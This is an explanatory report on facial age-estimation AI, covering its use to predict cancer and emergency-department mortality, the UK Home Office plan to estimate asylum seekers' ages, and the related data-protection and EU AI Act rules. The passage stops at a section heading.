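Haugg and colleagues first taught the new model, a neural network, what faces look like by training it to fill in hidden patches of more than 40 million pictures. They then trained it to estimate age using about 750,000 faces of known age. Its average error on a public collection of presumed healthy people was 5.1 years. If such errors followed a normal curve, the model would overestimate the age of about one healthy person in seventeen by at least ten years. It did so for roughly one patient in six in the Boston group.

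Face age predicted death only slightly better than chronological age. Among Maastricht patients aged 60 or over, the AUC for death within three months was 0.66 for the new face age, 0.64 for the original FaceAge and 0.63 for chronological age. The new model overestimated patients' ages by a median of 1.1 years in Boston and 4.4 years in Maastricht, so a cut-off set in Boston would flag far more people in Maastricht. Differences in the patients, cameras or lighting may explain the difference between the cities.

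The team trained its other new model to predict survival directly from photographs, without estimating age, using 34,389 patients whose survival was on record. More than half of the patients with the highest scores died within 90 days, compared with 2% of those with the lowest. The model ranked patients correctly by survival 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its accuracy may come from information already in the medical chart, because patients whose cancer had spread received much higher scores. Still, it appears to predict death better than a model that estimates age.

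#### Ageing between two photographs

The Boston team has also measured how fast face age changes. For each of about 2,300 patients who had at least two courses of radiotherapy, it divided the change in face age between two photographs by the time between them. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) gives the median survival of each group.

| Time between photographs | Fastest face ageing | Slowing face ageing |
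|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 4.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 to 2 years | 6.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 2 to 4 years | 15.2 months | 36.5 months |

*AI facial aging tool predicts cancer survival* (epocrates, 2026) reports that, after adjustment, faster facial ageing was associated with a 25% higher risk of death when the photographs were taken up to about a year apart, and a larger increase when they were further apart. Comparing a patient with their own earlier picture removes constant errors, such as those caused by an unusual face, but not errors that vary from day to day. Those daily errors, like the ones in NIST's estimates for the artist Noah Kalina, can be larger than the change from a few months of ageing. The method also works only for patients who needed radiotherapy twice, who are therefore not typical.

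#### The Danish emergency department

The largest recent study from another group comes from Copenhagen, where emergency department staff at Herlev Hospital sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. Indra Heckenbach and colleagues trained a model on photographs of more than 27,000 patients to predict who would die soon after arrival. The model scores the risk of death, not age (Pearson, 2026, *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality*).

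The usual early warning score combines breathing rate, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and consciousness. Senior researcher Morten Scheibye-Knudsen says the face model predicted early death 34% better than this score, according to IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026). Among patients staff had rated as low risk, the model also picked out a group whose risk of death was more than 13 times higher.

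That ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline risk. If 1 in 500 low-risk patients dies within a month, a risk 13 times higher is about 1 in 38, so about 37 of every 38 patients the model flags would survive the month. A flag could still justify an extra blood test.

### Steering treatment by the score

Using a face score to decide whom to treat first, or how intensively, is still a proposal. Neither the Boston nor the Copenhagen team reports that any hospital uses its score this way. Experts warn that the Boston tools are not ready for clinical use (Rice, 2026, *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*). The Danish researchers want prospective studies, which follow new patients from the start, and would combine the face score with vital signs and laboratory tests.

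The Danish team proposes using its model to prompt staff to watch a patient more closely, so a false alarm would waste some time and an extra test. The Boston team also wants to help doctors decide how intensively to treat a patient. According to the Harvard Gazette, a doctor might offer aggressive treatment to a biologically young patient and gentler treatment to a frailer patient of the same age. A wrong estimate could then deprive someone of treatment that would have helped.

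#### A fit 80-year-old

Suppose a woman of 80 has a small lung tumour and does not want surgery. Her doctors must choose between precise, high-dose radiotherapy and regular scans without treatment. FaceAge estimates her age as 70.

In the lung cancer study, 24% of patients died within two years, and the death rate over that period was about 35% higher for each extra decade of face age. If an 80-year-old who looks her age has a 24% risk of dying in that time, one who looks 70 would have a risk of about 18%. The second woman is more likely than her birth date suggests to live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy, so her score is a reason not to dismiss her as too old. The American Hospital Association's *Can a Selfie Really Estimate One's Age and Predict Cancer Outcomes?* (2025) points out that doctors may have biases about age. Doctors who see the score could reconsider.

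However, her doctors could learn more by asking what she does all day. In the same study, patients whose illness stopped them from working died within two years at 2.8 times the rate of more active patients. The face score would help her most if nobody had asked, or if her doctors had given her answer less weight because of her age.

#### A patient whose face misleads the model

Suppose a man of 70 has the same tumour and is just as active, but a skin disease that doesn't affect his lungs has left his face lined and scarred. The model estimates his age as 82. Patients who looked at least ten years older than they were had a 67% higher death rate over two years. Applying that increase to the same starting risk of 24% gives him about a 37% risk of dying in that time. His doctors might then choose scans over radiotherapy and leave a treatable cancer to grow, although only his skin is different.

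The size of such errors is uncertain. Haugg and colleagues tested their model on pictures of people before and after cosmetic surgery, and with and without make-up. Only nose surgery changed the estimate significantly, by 1.1 years on average. But large shifts in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. The team told the Harvard Gazette in 2026 that it was still working on make-up, plastic surgery and different skin types.

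Ethnicity could mislead the model in the same way. Bontempi and colleagues found that it slightly affected FaceAge's estimates. The lung cancer study had too few Black and Asian patients to settle the question, since 95% of its patients were White, 21 were Black and 4 were Asian. In the much larger group that Haugg and colleagues studied, the gap between face and real age separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well among Black and Hispanic patients than among White and Asian ones. A hospital that applied one cut-off to everybody would be relying equally on a measure that predicts risk less well for some patients.

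#### Prognosis is not the same as benefit

A doctor could not decide whom to treat from a survival forecast alone, even a perfect one, because a patient with a poor outlook may gain more from radiotherapy than one who would do well without it. The studies followed patients who had received radiotherapy or were candidates for it, so they show who lived longer but not who gained most from the treatment.

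The results may also be affected by the eyeball test, because doctors saw these patients' faces and may have treated older-looking ones less intensively. That would make looking old appear more dangerous than it is. The researchers adjusted for whether treatment aimed at a cure, but this captures only part of such decisions. A trial could give the score to randomly chosen doctors and compare how their patients fare with how other doctors' patients do.

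### Photographs taken for other purposes

FaceAge was trained on pictures from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia. The new model began with WebFace42M, a collection other researchers had built for face recognition. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* describes models trained on police mugshots. Actors pose for publicity, while people under arrest have little say in whether the police photograph them, but neither group agreed to have their pictures used to predict when other people will die.

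The researchers can reply that each picture contributes very little, that the software gives no information about the people pictured, and that patients may benefit. This is a reasonable defence of academic work, but it is weaker once money is involved. The collections behind FaceAge were available for non-commercial academic research, yet Mass General Brigham has applied for a patent based partly on the study's results, and has filed provisional patents on two later algorithms. If a company licensed the software, it would profit from pictures whose owners released them for research or never released them at all.

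Staff took patients' photographs to make sure the right person received the right treatment, so reusing them for research raises a different problem. An ethics board waived consent for the lung cancer study because it used existing records, posed minimal risk, involved no contact with patients and included many who had died and could not be asked. Nobody's care depended on the result.

Those reasons no longer apply when the score becomes part of care, because the patient is alive and present, and the score may change their treatment. Doctors have long judged faces without asking permission, but patients expect a doctor to look at them, and few would expect an identification photo to be used to forecast their death. Unlike a doctor's impression, which fades, a score can also stay in the record for years, where other doctors and perhaps insurers may read it. A hospital could explain the score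 when it takes the photo and let patients refuse, with almost no extra effort.

### Knowledge that patients may not want

Some people with cancer don't want to know how long they are likely to live. If a hospital calculates the score automatically, the doctor may know something the patient would have preferred nobody to find out. Hiding the score would respect the patient's wish not to know, but would also conceal a reason for the treatment on offer. Hospitals can avoid both problems by asking patients before calculating the score, as they do before many genetic tests.

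Healthy people can already get an age estimate from the FaceAge web portal. Participation is voluntary, and their pictures may help the team test the model on a more varied group, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026). A 45-year-old smoker who gets an estimate of 52 may think they have lost seven years of life, but *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) points out that FaceAge does not estimate how many years a person has left.

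Haugg and colleagues think this kind of feedback could be useful for showing people the effect of changing their habits. In their data, current smokers looked older than former smokers, who looked older than people who had never smoked. The comparison is between different people, so it does not prove that quitting would lower a smoker's face age. The feedback might still encourage smokers to quit, although skin-age apps that sell serum motivate their users in a similar way.

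### Age discrimination

Raymond Mak, one of the Boston team's leaders, argues that medicine already uses age, but crudely. Doctors enter a patient's date of birth into risk calculators for surgery and cancer care, although 75-year-olds vary widely in health. He sees no reason to keep using calendar age if a better measure of the body's condition exists. On this view, face age reduces age discrimination by protecting fit 80-year-olds.

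The same measure could penalise people who look old for their age. Smoking, heavy drinking and drug use were all associated with an older-looking face in the Boston data, and years of outdoor work also age the skin. People who have had hard lives would therefore get high scores more often, and perhaps less treatment as a result. Where the score reflects frailty, supporters can rightly argue that a harsh treatment a healthier patient would survive does not help a frail one. But with an AUC of about 0.6 in the lung cancer study, any cut-off would misclassify many patients.

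Women may also be at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues found them more likely than men to look at least ten years older than their age, and the Boston model that predicts survival directly gave women higher risk scores. Yet in the lung cancer study, men died at a 65% higher rate than women after adjustment. The studies covered different groups of patients, so the mismatch doesn't prove bias, but a hospital would need to explain it before using either score to ration care.

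### Insurers

Life insurers have tried products based on applicants' selfies since about 2017. Bontempi and colleagues, who built a model that estimates survival from faces, warn that health, disability and life insurers could misuse it to decide whom to cover.

An insurer could defend the practice by pointing out that life insurance already costs more for older people and smokers, and that a selfie is quicker than a blood test. An accurate estimate would also lower the price for people who age well, so those who look young might welcome it.

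The evidence for such pricing is thin, however. The hazard ratios for FaceAge come from people who already had cancer, most of them over 60, while many applicants for life insurance are younger and healthy. The Danish twins are closer to the general population, but people, not software, guessed their ages. If an insurer applied the 15% per decade to the 45-year-old smoker, her seven extra years would raise her expected death rate by about 10%. Some of those years come from smoking, which she has already declared, so the insurer would charge her twice for smoking unless its formula considered her smoking and her apparent age together.

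The applicant would also find it hard to contest the result. She can correct a wrong date of birth with a certificate or a wrong blood result with another test, but no document proves how old her body is. Bontempi and colleagues call for strong regulatory oversight as a first step. This is more urgent because the FaceAge code is public, and Haugg and colleagues planned to publish their new age model as well. Other scientists need that access to check the work, but an insurer could download the same files.

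## Estimating the age of asylum seekers

Many asylum seekers reach the UK without identity papers, and the Home Office plans to give its officers a software estimate of a person's age from their face when they doubt the age the person has given. Illness and hardship can make a face look older, which may be useful to a doctor but can mislead an immigration officer deciding whether someone is under 18. Mistaking a child for an adult is more serious here than in a shop, where it lets a teenager buy alcohol, because a child who has told the truth about their age can lose protection.

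### What follows from each mistake

When officers doubt that someone is a child, they make an "initial age decision", often soon after the person has crossed the Channel in a small boat. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), officers treat the person as an adult only if two of them independently find that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". If the person does not meet that test but officers still have doubts, they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority. Social workers there may settle the question in hours or spend up to eight weeks on a full assessment, which also covers schooling, social history and behaviour.

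A child whom officers mistake for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal, according to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the Dutch journalism non-profit Lighthouse Reports. Jha (2026) adds in *Classified Before Heard* that the local authority's duty to house children no longer applies in the same way, that the child goes to the asylum interview without a responsible adult, and that officials judge the child's story less generously and may not consider forms of persecution specific to children.

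The child cannot appeal against the initial decision, only seek judicial review. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the policy, reasoning that people should challenge wrong decisions individually. That is hard for a teenager who has just arrived and usually has no lawyer. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported the case of Jean, who had fled central Africa and said he was 16. By his account, border officials told him he was too tall to be 16, put his age at 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults.

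The opposite mistake, accepting an adult as a child, places him in a school or children's home, where he may endanger the children and takes up care meant for them. The Home Office treats both mistakes as safeguarding failures, but its guide has no figures on how often such an adult has harmed a child. Without them, nobody can say how many wrongly rejected children should count as much as one wrongly accepted adult.

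Both harms depend partly on where people live while their age is in doubt. Under a 2026 Home Office instruction, staff in immigration detention must give people whose age is disputed their own room if a risk assessment requires it, because they may be children. Separate housing outside detention would reduce both harms, though it would cost more and could isolate a frightened 16-year-old.

### How often officers get it wrong now

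In the year to March 2026, 6,420 people had their first age assessment, about 7% of those who claimed asylum, according to the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026). Home Office records now list 43% of the 6,420 as adults. This figure uses each person's latest recorded age, although POST describes it as the share "initially assessed as adults". The share judged adult at first is higher. Of the 3,720 people first assessed between July and December 2025, about half (1,885) were initially judged to be adults.

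By April 2026, the position of those 1,885 people was as follows:

| Later assessment | People |
|---|---|
| None recorded | 936 |
| Pending | 377 |
| Found to be a child | 326 |
| Any other result | 246 |

The widely quoted figure of 17% comes from these 326 children. It is a provisional minimum for the share of decisions reversed, because hundreds of cases were still open. Among people whose second assessment had produced a result, 57% were found to be children. If the pending cases go the same way, the overall figure will rise to about 29%. But the people who get a second assessment are probably those with the best grounds for one, so the 57% cannot be applied to everyone whom officers judge to be an adult. The second assessments can also be wrong.

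The borders inspector, who reports independently on the Home Office's immigration work, examined 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. According to Jha, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. POST reports that the inspector also found inconsistent decisions. He met young people who felt "disbelieved and dismissed", and he thought the Home Office faced an "uphill task" in persuading the public to trust it on age.

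Some adults do claim to be children. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 274 people admitted to officers that they were adults. Social workers, who have more time and information, still found that 28% of the people they assessed were adults. Some of these people may not have lied, because not everyone knows their date of birth. Replying to the inspector, the Home Office welcomed his observation that having no initial check might encourage adults to claim to be children.

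### The UK plan and the leaked tests

The government announced the plan in July 2025 and at first hoped to introduce the software by 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. The target is now 2027, after tests throughout 2026. Angela Eagle, then the minister responsible, called face estimation the "most cost-effective" option, and the department dropped its earlier plans for X-rays and scans. Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) paraphrases this as "the cheapest option", which omits the claim that the software works.

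The British firm Akhter Computers holds the contract, which is worth £322,000 over three years from 1 June 2026, and Cognitec supplies the software, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. At the recent rate of initial decisions, the contract costs less than £20 per decision, excluding staff and cameras.

Officers would use the software only in disputed cases and would not scan anyone they already accept as a child. They would remain responsible for the decision and weigh the estimate alongside everything else they know. The guide compares "significantly over 18" to a shop's challenge age but does not specify an age. It also does not cover what happens when an officer's judgement differs from the software's estimate.

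The Home Office has not published its test results. When Lighthouse Reports asked for an internal evaluation under freedom of information law, the department refused, saying it needed a "safe space" for debate. The journalists then obtained a leaked copy dated April 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, officials ran seven algorithms on 2.5 million pictures, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when disputes about age usually begin. Those pictures were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

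The best algorithm, whose supplier the journalists could not identify, estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. Its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years, and sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in age disputes in 2025.

Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. On border webcam pictures, it estimated more than two thirds of 16-year-olds to be over 18. On the better pictures from immigration offices, it did so for more than a third. These alarming figures are for a pass mark of 18, which would be a poor fit for a rule about people "significantly over 18". On office pictures, an earlier Cognitec algorithm estimated only 2.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over. A higher mark would prevent many children from being classed as adults, but the remaining errors would be more unequal between regions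 of origin. At a mark of 24, a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than ten times as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classed as an adult.

### The case for a second opinion

The government's argument is stronger than the ministers' slogans suggest:

1. Officers have to decide at once how to treat a person without papers, and no method can determine the exact age.
2. At present they judge by appearance and demeanour, under pressure, and they are often wrong.
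3. The software gives the same answer for the same photograph, whoever is on duty, and researchers can measure its errors.
4. Officers would keep the decision, and people would keep the benefit of the doubt.
5. An estimate would therefore add information without removing any protection.

The software could also help children. If the officers who met Jean had seen an estimate of 17, they would have had a reason to hesitate before recording 26. People judging age by eye, without software, made most of the 326 decisions that were later reversed, and keeping the present system also harms children.

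An age estimate close to 18 adds little to an officer's own judgement. The Home Office says the top systems have an average error of 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18. If errors of that size follow a normal curve, an estimate of 20 is only about 1.6 times as likely for a person of 20 as for one of 17, so it should hardly change an officer's mind. An estimate of 26 is nearly 30 times as likely for a person of 22 as for one of 17, although the real advantage is smaller because very large errors are more common than the curve predicts. The software would therefore be most informative about people who look well over 18, whom officers are already most confident about, and least informative near 18, where most disputes are hard. Of the 4,275 unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026, 83% were 16 or 17, according to the Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026).

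The consistency of software also has both benefits and drawbacks. Two officers may err in different directions, and the rule that both must agree then protects the child. But if software overestimates the ages of West African teenagers, it will do so at every port on every shift.

### The objections of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, 63 organisations asked the Home Office to halt the plan. Their open letter, which the legal campaign group Foxglove prepared with Human Rights Watch, appears in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). Besides bias and errors near the age of 18, it raises three main objections.

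The first objection concerns the effect of hardship on faces. Malnutrition, dehydration, lack of sleep, violence and exposure to salt water can all make a teenager look older, and all are uncommon among people in visa photographs. The leaked evaluation partly supports this objection. Stress from trauma or travel appeared to affect accuracy, but the evaluators could not separate its effect from that of the poor-quality pictures. Medical research on face age also makes the objection plausible, since it found that illness and smoking are associated with an older-looking face, though in much older people. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect in teenage refugees.

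The groups also argue that the software cannot be both lawful and accurate, because to estimate these children's ages correctly it would need training pictures of them, which they cannot validly consent to supply. This argument goes too far, because a government department can rely on its public task instead of consent, as it presumably would for the scan itself. It must still show that using the pictures is necessary and proportionate. Children who never chose to be part of a test also have a strong claim to know what happens to their photographs.

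Consent is a harder problem at the border than elsewhere in this field. People who have just arrived by small boat cannot freely refuse a request from the officials who will decide where to house them, and they may fear that officials will take a refusal as a sign of lying. The Home Office guide does not mention a right to refuse. Asking for consent in those conditions would be a formality, so protection has to come from limits on how officials may use the estimate. POST notes that the Equality Act may also apply if the software works less well for some groups.

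The third objection is secrecy. The groups asked for the test results, the data protection and equality impact assessments, and an explanation of how people could contest an estimate. In October, Foxglove's campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood* still accused Mahmood, the Home Secretary, of refusing to publish the impact assessments. The government also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age estimation days before it announced the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects this was because its members would have been "quite damning", according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. He says the Home Office argued that the members' expertise was not relevant to face estimation. Cole disagrees because the software is meant to interpret biological changes, which the members had spent their careers studying.

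Social workers object for a different reason. In 2026 the head of the British Association of Social Workers said that "the social work method" is the best way to assess age, POST reports. Her profession has an interest in that conclusion, but Home Office statisticians also say that social workers have more time, more expertise and a wider range of information than border officers. However, social workers cannot spend weeks assessing every arrival before anyone decides where that person will sleep that night. Their objection is therefore strongest against using an estimate to deny people a social worker's assessment altogether.

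### Whether "advisory only" is an answer

The Home Office answers most criticism by saying that the software only assists officials. It told Lighthouse Reports that the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgement" and that officials will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that the software could help, but only as advice. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch calls this a "well-established phenomenon" and is not much reassured by the description of the software as "assistive".

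There is no direct evidence on whether border officers defer to age-estimation software. The nearest comparison in the medical research on faces is the FaceAge experiment, where doctors who had seen a risk model's output nearly matched the model's accuracy, as one would expect if they largely deferred to it. Any deference helped them because the model was more accurate than they were. Nobody has shown whether border officers or the software estimate age more accurately, so nobody knows whether deference would help there.

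The age estimate is worth the Home Office's money only if it changes some decisions, and in those cases it is decisive, whoever signs the form. Calling it "advisory" establishes who is responsible, but the number of children who end up in adult hotels depends on which decisions the estimate changes and in which direction.

The two-officer rule is especially vulnerable to this technology because it protects children by having two people judge age independently. If both officers see "estimated age 24" on a screen before deciding, their agreement no longer counts as two independent opinions. An officer who treats that person as a child would also have to explain why he disregarded the estimate, while one who accepts it could cite it as justification. Alex Norris, the border security minister, has added to the pressure by promising that the technology will ensure that "those who game the system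 are identified, detained and removed".

Jha adds that the estimate would come at the stage with the fewest safeguards, before a social worker or, usually, a lawyer is involved, and that calling the tool assistive keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI. Using an estimate at that stage differs from using one to advise a judge, who must give reasons and whose ruling can be appealed.

Two changes would make the estimate more advisory in practice. Officers could record their own judgement before seeing it, which would keep their first opinions independent and show when they changed their minds. The Home Office could also let the estimate count only in the person's favour. Someone like Jean would then be referred to a social worker if the estimate was low, but a high estimate could not be used to classify a person of doubtful age as an adult. This would answer most of the objections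 about children, but it would not help find the adults whom ministers want to identify.

### What a fair trial would measure

Comparing the software's estimates with true ages is not enough, because the Home Office wants to use them to improve officers' decisions. A fair trial would have to compare decisions made with an estimate and decisions made without one. It could run in stages:

1. Officers decide as they do now, while the software analyses the first-encounter photographs and nobody at the border sees the results.
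2. Social workers who have seen neither the estimate nor the officers' decision assess everyone whom the officers judged to be an adult, and a sample of the others.
3. If the software would have corrected more mistakes than it caused, randomly chosen teams of officers start to see the estimate after recording their own view. The other teams carry on without it.

The first stage would put no child at extra risk. The second is the most expensive. It is also the most important, because about half of the people first judged to be adults in late 2025 had no later assessment on record, so any mistakes among them go undetected. Social workers also make mistakes, so the trial should check their assessments against genuine documents whenever these become available.

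The results should include the share of children judged to be adults and the share of adults judged to be children, each broken down by age, sex and region of birth. They should also show how often officers changed their minds and how often the change was right. The 500 or so first-encounter photographs in the leaked evaluation are too few for this breakdown. If officers got 17% of cases wrong, a sample of 500 would measure that rate to within about three percentage points, but the margin for a group of 50 girls from one region would be ten points. Officers made 4,320 initial decisions in nine months, so a trial could collect a few thousand cases in half a year.

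A trial should also test another way of spending the same money, such as a short interview with a social worker at the port, because the software might do better than a tired officer but worse than the interview.

According to POST, Human Rights Watch objected in 2025 that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings. The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its testing and trial reports. This is a real improvement on the Home Office reviewing its own work, but a review of reports can only assess what the trials measured. The Home Office has not said whether its trials will cover officers' behaviour as well as the algorithm's errors.

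### Other countries

Bacciarelli calls the British plan a "world-first" and expects other European countries to follow if it goes ahead. A July 2025 European Parliament briefing raised the possibility of using AI to help determine applicants' ages, but this is far short of a government programme.

Ireland has moved towards the kind of test that Britain abandoned. *Young asylum seekers may face medical tests to determine age* (The Irish Times, June 2026) reported that young people there could face medical tests "as a last resort" in age disputes. Those who are clearly children would go straight to Tusla, the state's child and family agency, without assessment. The Children's Rights Alliance, an Irish campaign group, called the tests "unreliable, unnecessary, and possibly invasive". The Home Office's best argument for using photographs instead is that they are less invasive than a medical examination,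 but both methods are open to the criticism that they are unreliable.

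## Rules for collecting, keeping and reusing face images

The law imposes duties at every stage of handling a face image, from the request for a picture to its possible reuse as training data. Suppose the 45-year-old smoker lives in Madrid and an adult website there, which has hired a supplier to estimate ages, asks her for a selfie. The two companies may delete her picture after a second or keep it for years.

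### Before she takes the selfie

On 26 March 2026, Spain's Supreme Court held that merely requesting personal data counts as processing it, as Garrigues' *Latest developments in digital law and technological innovation* (2026) reports. In Spain, a website therefore needs a lawful basis and a notice before it shows a visitor the request, even if the visitor then closes the page.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When Yoti estimates ages for other companies' websites, those companies are the controllers and Yoti is the processor, according to PPC Land. Yoti is the controller for its own Digital ID app, which lets people prove their identity once and reuse the result.

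The website remains responsible when it hires a supplier. It must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and sign a contract that limits the supplier to the website's instructions. Each company's role depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it. If the supplier decides to use the smoker's selfie to improve its own software, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

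This division of roles works badly when the controller knows less than the processor. Cadillac Fairview was responsible for five million face templates that its supplier had stored without its knowledge. A small website is even less able to inspect a supplier's servers. Before signing a contract, though, it can ask what data leaves the visitor's phone, when the supplier deletes it, and whether the supplier uses any of it to train its models.

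#### The impact assessment

The GDPR requires a controller to write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and POST lists this among the duties of UK organisations that estimate age from faces. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. The Madrid website would have to compare the selfie with alternatives such as a bank check, estimate how many adults will fail the selfie check, and plan for a leak that links faces to pornography. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the website must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

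The AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, fines organisations that neglect this step even when no data leaks. In November 2025 it fined the airport operator Aena €10 million for introducing face recognition at boarding without completing the assessment, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2025). Aena called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court. PPC Land's *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (2026) gives the fine as €1.8 million, but €10 million is the sum Aena said it would contest. In March 2026 the AEPD also fined FC Barcelona €500,000 over a deficient assessment of facial and voice data from about 143,000 members. Both cases concerned systems that recognise people, but the duty to carry out an assessment does not depend on whether a system does so.

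The European Commission paid for an open-source age verification app and in April 2026 urged member states to deploy one by the end of the year. PPC Land reports that, according to documents released in July, the Commission held no privacy impact assessment written specifically for the app because it considered this the publisher's job. That is legally sound, since the publisher will be the data controller, but by then the designers will already have made many of the choices that determine the risk.

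The organisation that wants the system writes its own impact assessment, which is a weakness. The GDPR also does not require it to publish the assessment, so the smoker will probably never see the one that covers her selfie.

#### Lawful basis and notice

More adult websites will soon be able to rely on a legal duty as their lawful basis for checking ages. On 16 June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states can compel platforms based in other member states to verify ages, subject to procedural conditions.

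The website must also tell the smoker who is collecting her picture, why, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. People may not read these details if they appear only in a linked privacy policy. The AEPD criticised Yoti's app for letting people accept the privacy policy without opening it. Children need an explanation they can understand, and POST notes that UK organisations must provide one.

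### Parental consent

Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service using their data from the age of 16, but each country may lower this to as young as 13. Spain has chosen 14 and the UK 13. Below that age a parent must agree, and the service must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. The rule applies only when the service relies on consent. A platform that estimates a child's age because the law requires it does not need a parent's permission for the estimate.

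The check on the child can be weak even at a company that sells age checks. In Spain, Yoti's own app relied on new users' word about their age. It offered them two buttons, "I am 14 or over" and "I am 13 or under", and continued only if they pressed the first.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. In 2023 Yoti, the video game ratings board ESRB and the child-safety company SuperAwesome asked the FTC to approve age estimates from face images as a way to obtain that consent. The parent would take a selfie, and the software would check that they were an adult. In March 2024 the FTC declined without ruling on the method's merits, because it expected NIST's evaluation to provide better evidence. The companies remained free to apply again.

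Accuracy is probably not the biggest obstacle. If the pass mark were 25, the daughter could give herself permission only if the software overestimated her age by 14 years. This would be rare, even though large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts. A 17-year-old brother would be a greater risk, and so would any adult who is not her parent, because the software cannot tell whether the person in front of the camera has a child. But some methods that the FTC already accepts share this flaw, such as card payments, which a stranger could make.

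When the FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, it approved a different use of face images, to verify the identity of a consenting parent. The parent can submit a photo ID, which software compares with a new picture of the parent's face, and a trained employee then confirms the match. The company must promptly delete the ID and the picture afterward. This method gives better evidence of who is consenting, but the parent has to disclose their name and ID. The amended rule also added faceprints to the list of children's personal information.

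A service often has to process a child's face to estimate their age before it can know that it needs a parent's consent. In the US, the FTC removed most of the legal risk from that step in February 2026, when it decided not to pursue companies for such checks.

### The EU AI Act at the moment of estimation

If the numbers computed from a face count as biometric data under the EU AI Act, software that uses them to judge whether someone is over 18 is a biometric categorisation system, because Recital 16 lists age as one of the categories. The act bans systems that use biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not ban age estimation.

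#### The duty to inform

Article 50(3) requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to clearly inform people that the system is operating by the time they are first exposed to it. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Madrid website can comply with one line of text next to the camera button. The duty matters more where people don't know that a camera is estimating their age, as with a shop screen that profiles passers-by. An operator that keeps only totals could no longer cite anonymity as a reason not to tell people, unless it persuades a court that its software uses no biometric data. But Article 50 only requires operators to inform people, so it gives shoppers no right to walk past without being scanned.

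#### Whether age estimation is high-risk

High-risk systems face much heavier duties under the EU AI Act, including risk management, human oversight, logs, and training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative. Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". It does not mention age, and the wording can be read as either including or excluding it.

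On the stricter reading, age is a protected characteristic because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids age discrimination, so a system that admits or refuses people by estimated age would be high-risk. The narrower reading relies on Recital 54, which links this entry to the characteristics that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. These include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age.

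The narrower reading is more persuasive because the recital addresses this entry specifically, though recitals can only guide interpretation, not override the text. The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them in July 2026. A cautious supplier would meet the data-quality rules anyway, because they address the uneven errors that NIST measured.

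Some uses are high-risk for reasons unrelated to biometrics. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, so it would apply to an insurer that charged the smoker more because she looks 52. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment will often be high-risk too, as a medical device.

#### The exception for product previews

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 gives the example of an online marketplace whose filters classify facial or body features so that shoppers can preview a product on themselves. It adds that the feature must be unusable without the main service, and that the company must not have built it in to avoid the rules.

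Software that places lipstick on a shopper's lips fits this exception well. A skin-age estimate fits badly because Olay can sell serum without telling the smoker that her skin looks 52, and she can get the estimate without buying anything. Olay could argue that its service is personalised advice, which requires an analysis of the face, but the advice could rest on wrinkles and dark spots without assigning her an age. An adult website could not use the exception either, because the law, rather than the technology, makes an age check necessary.

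#### The dates now in force

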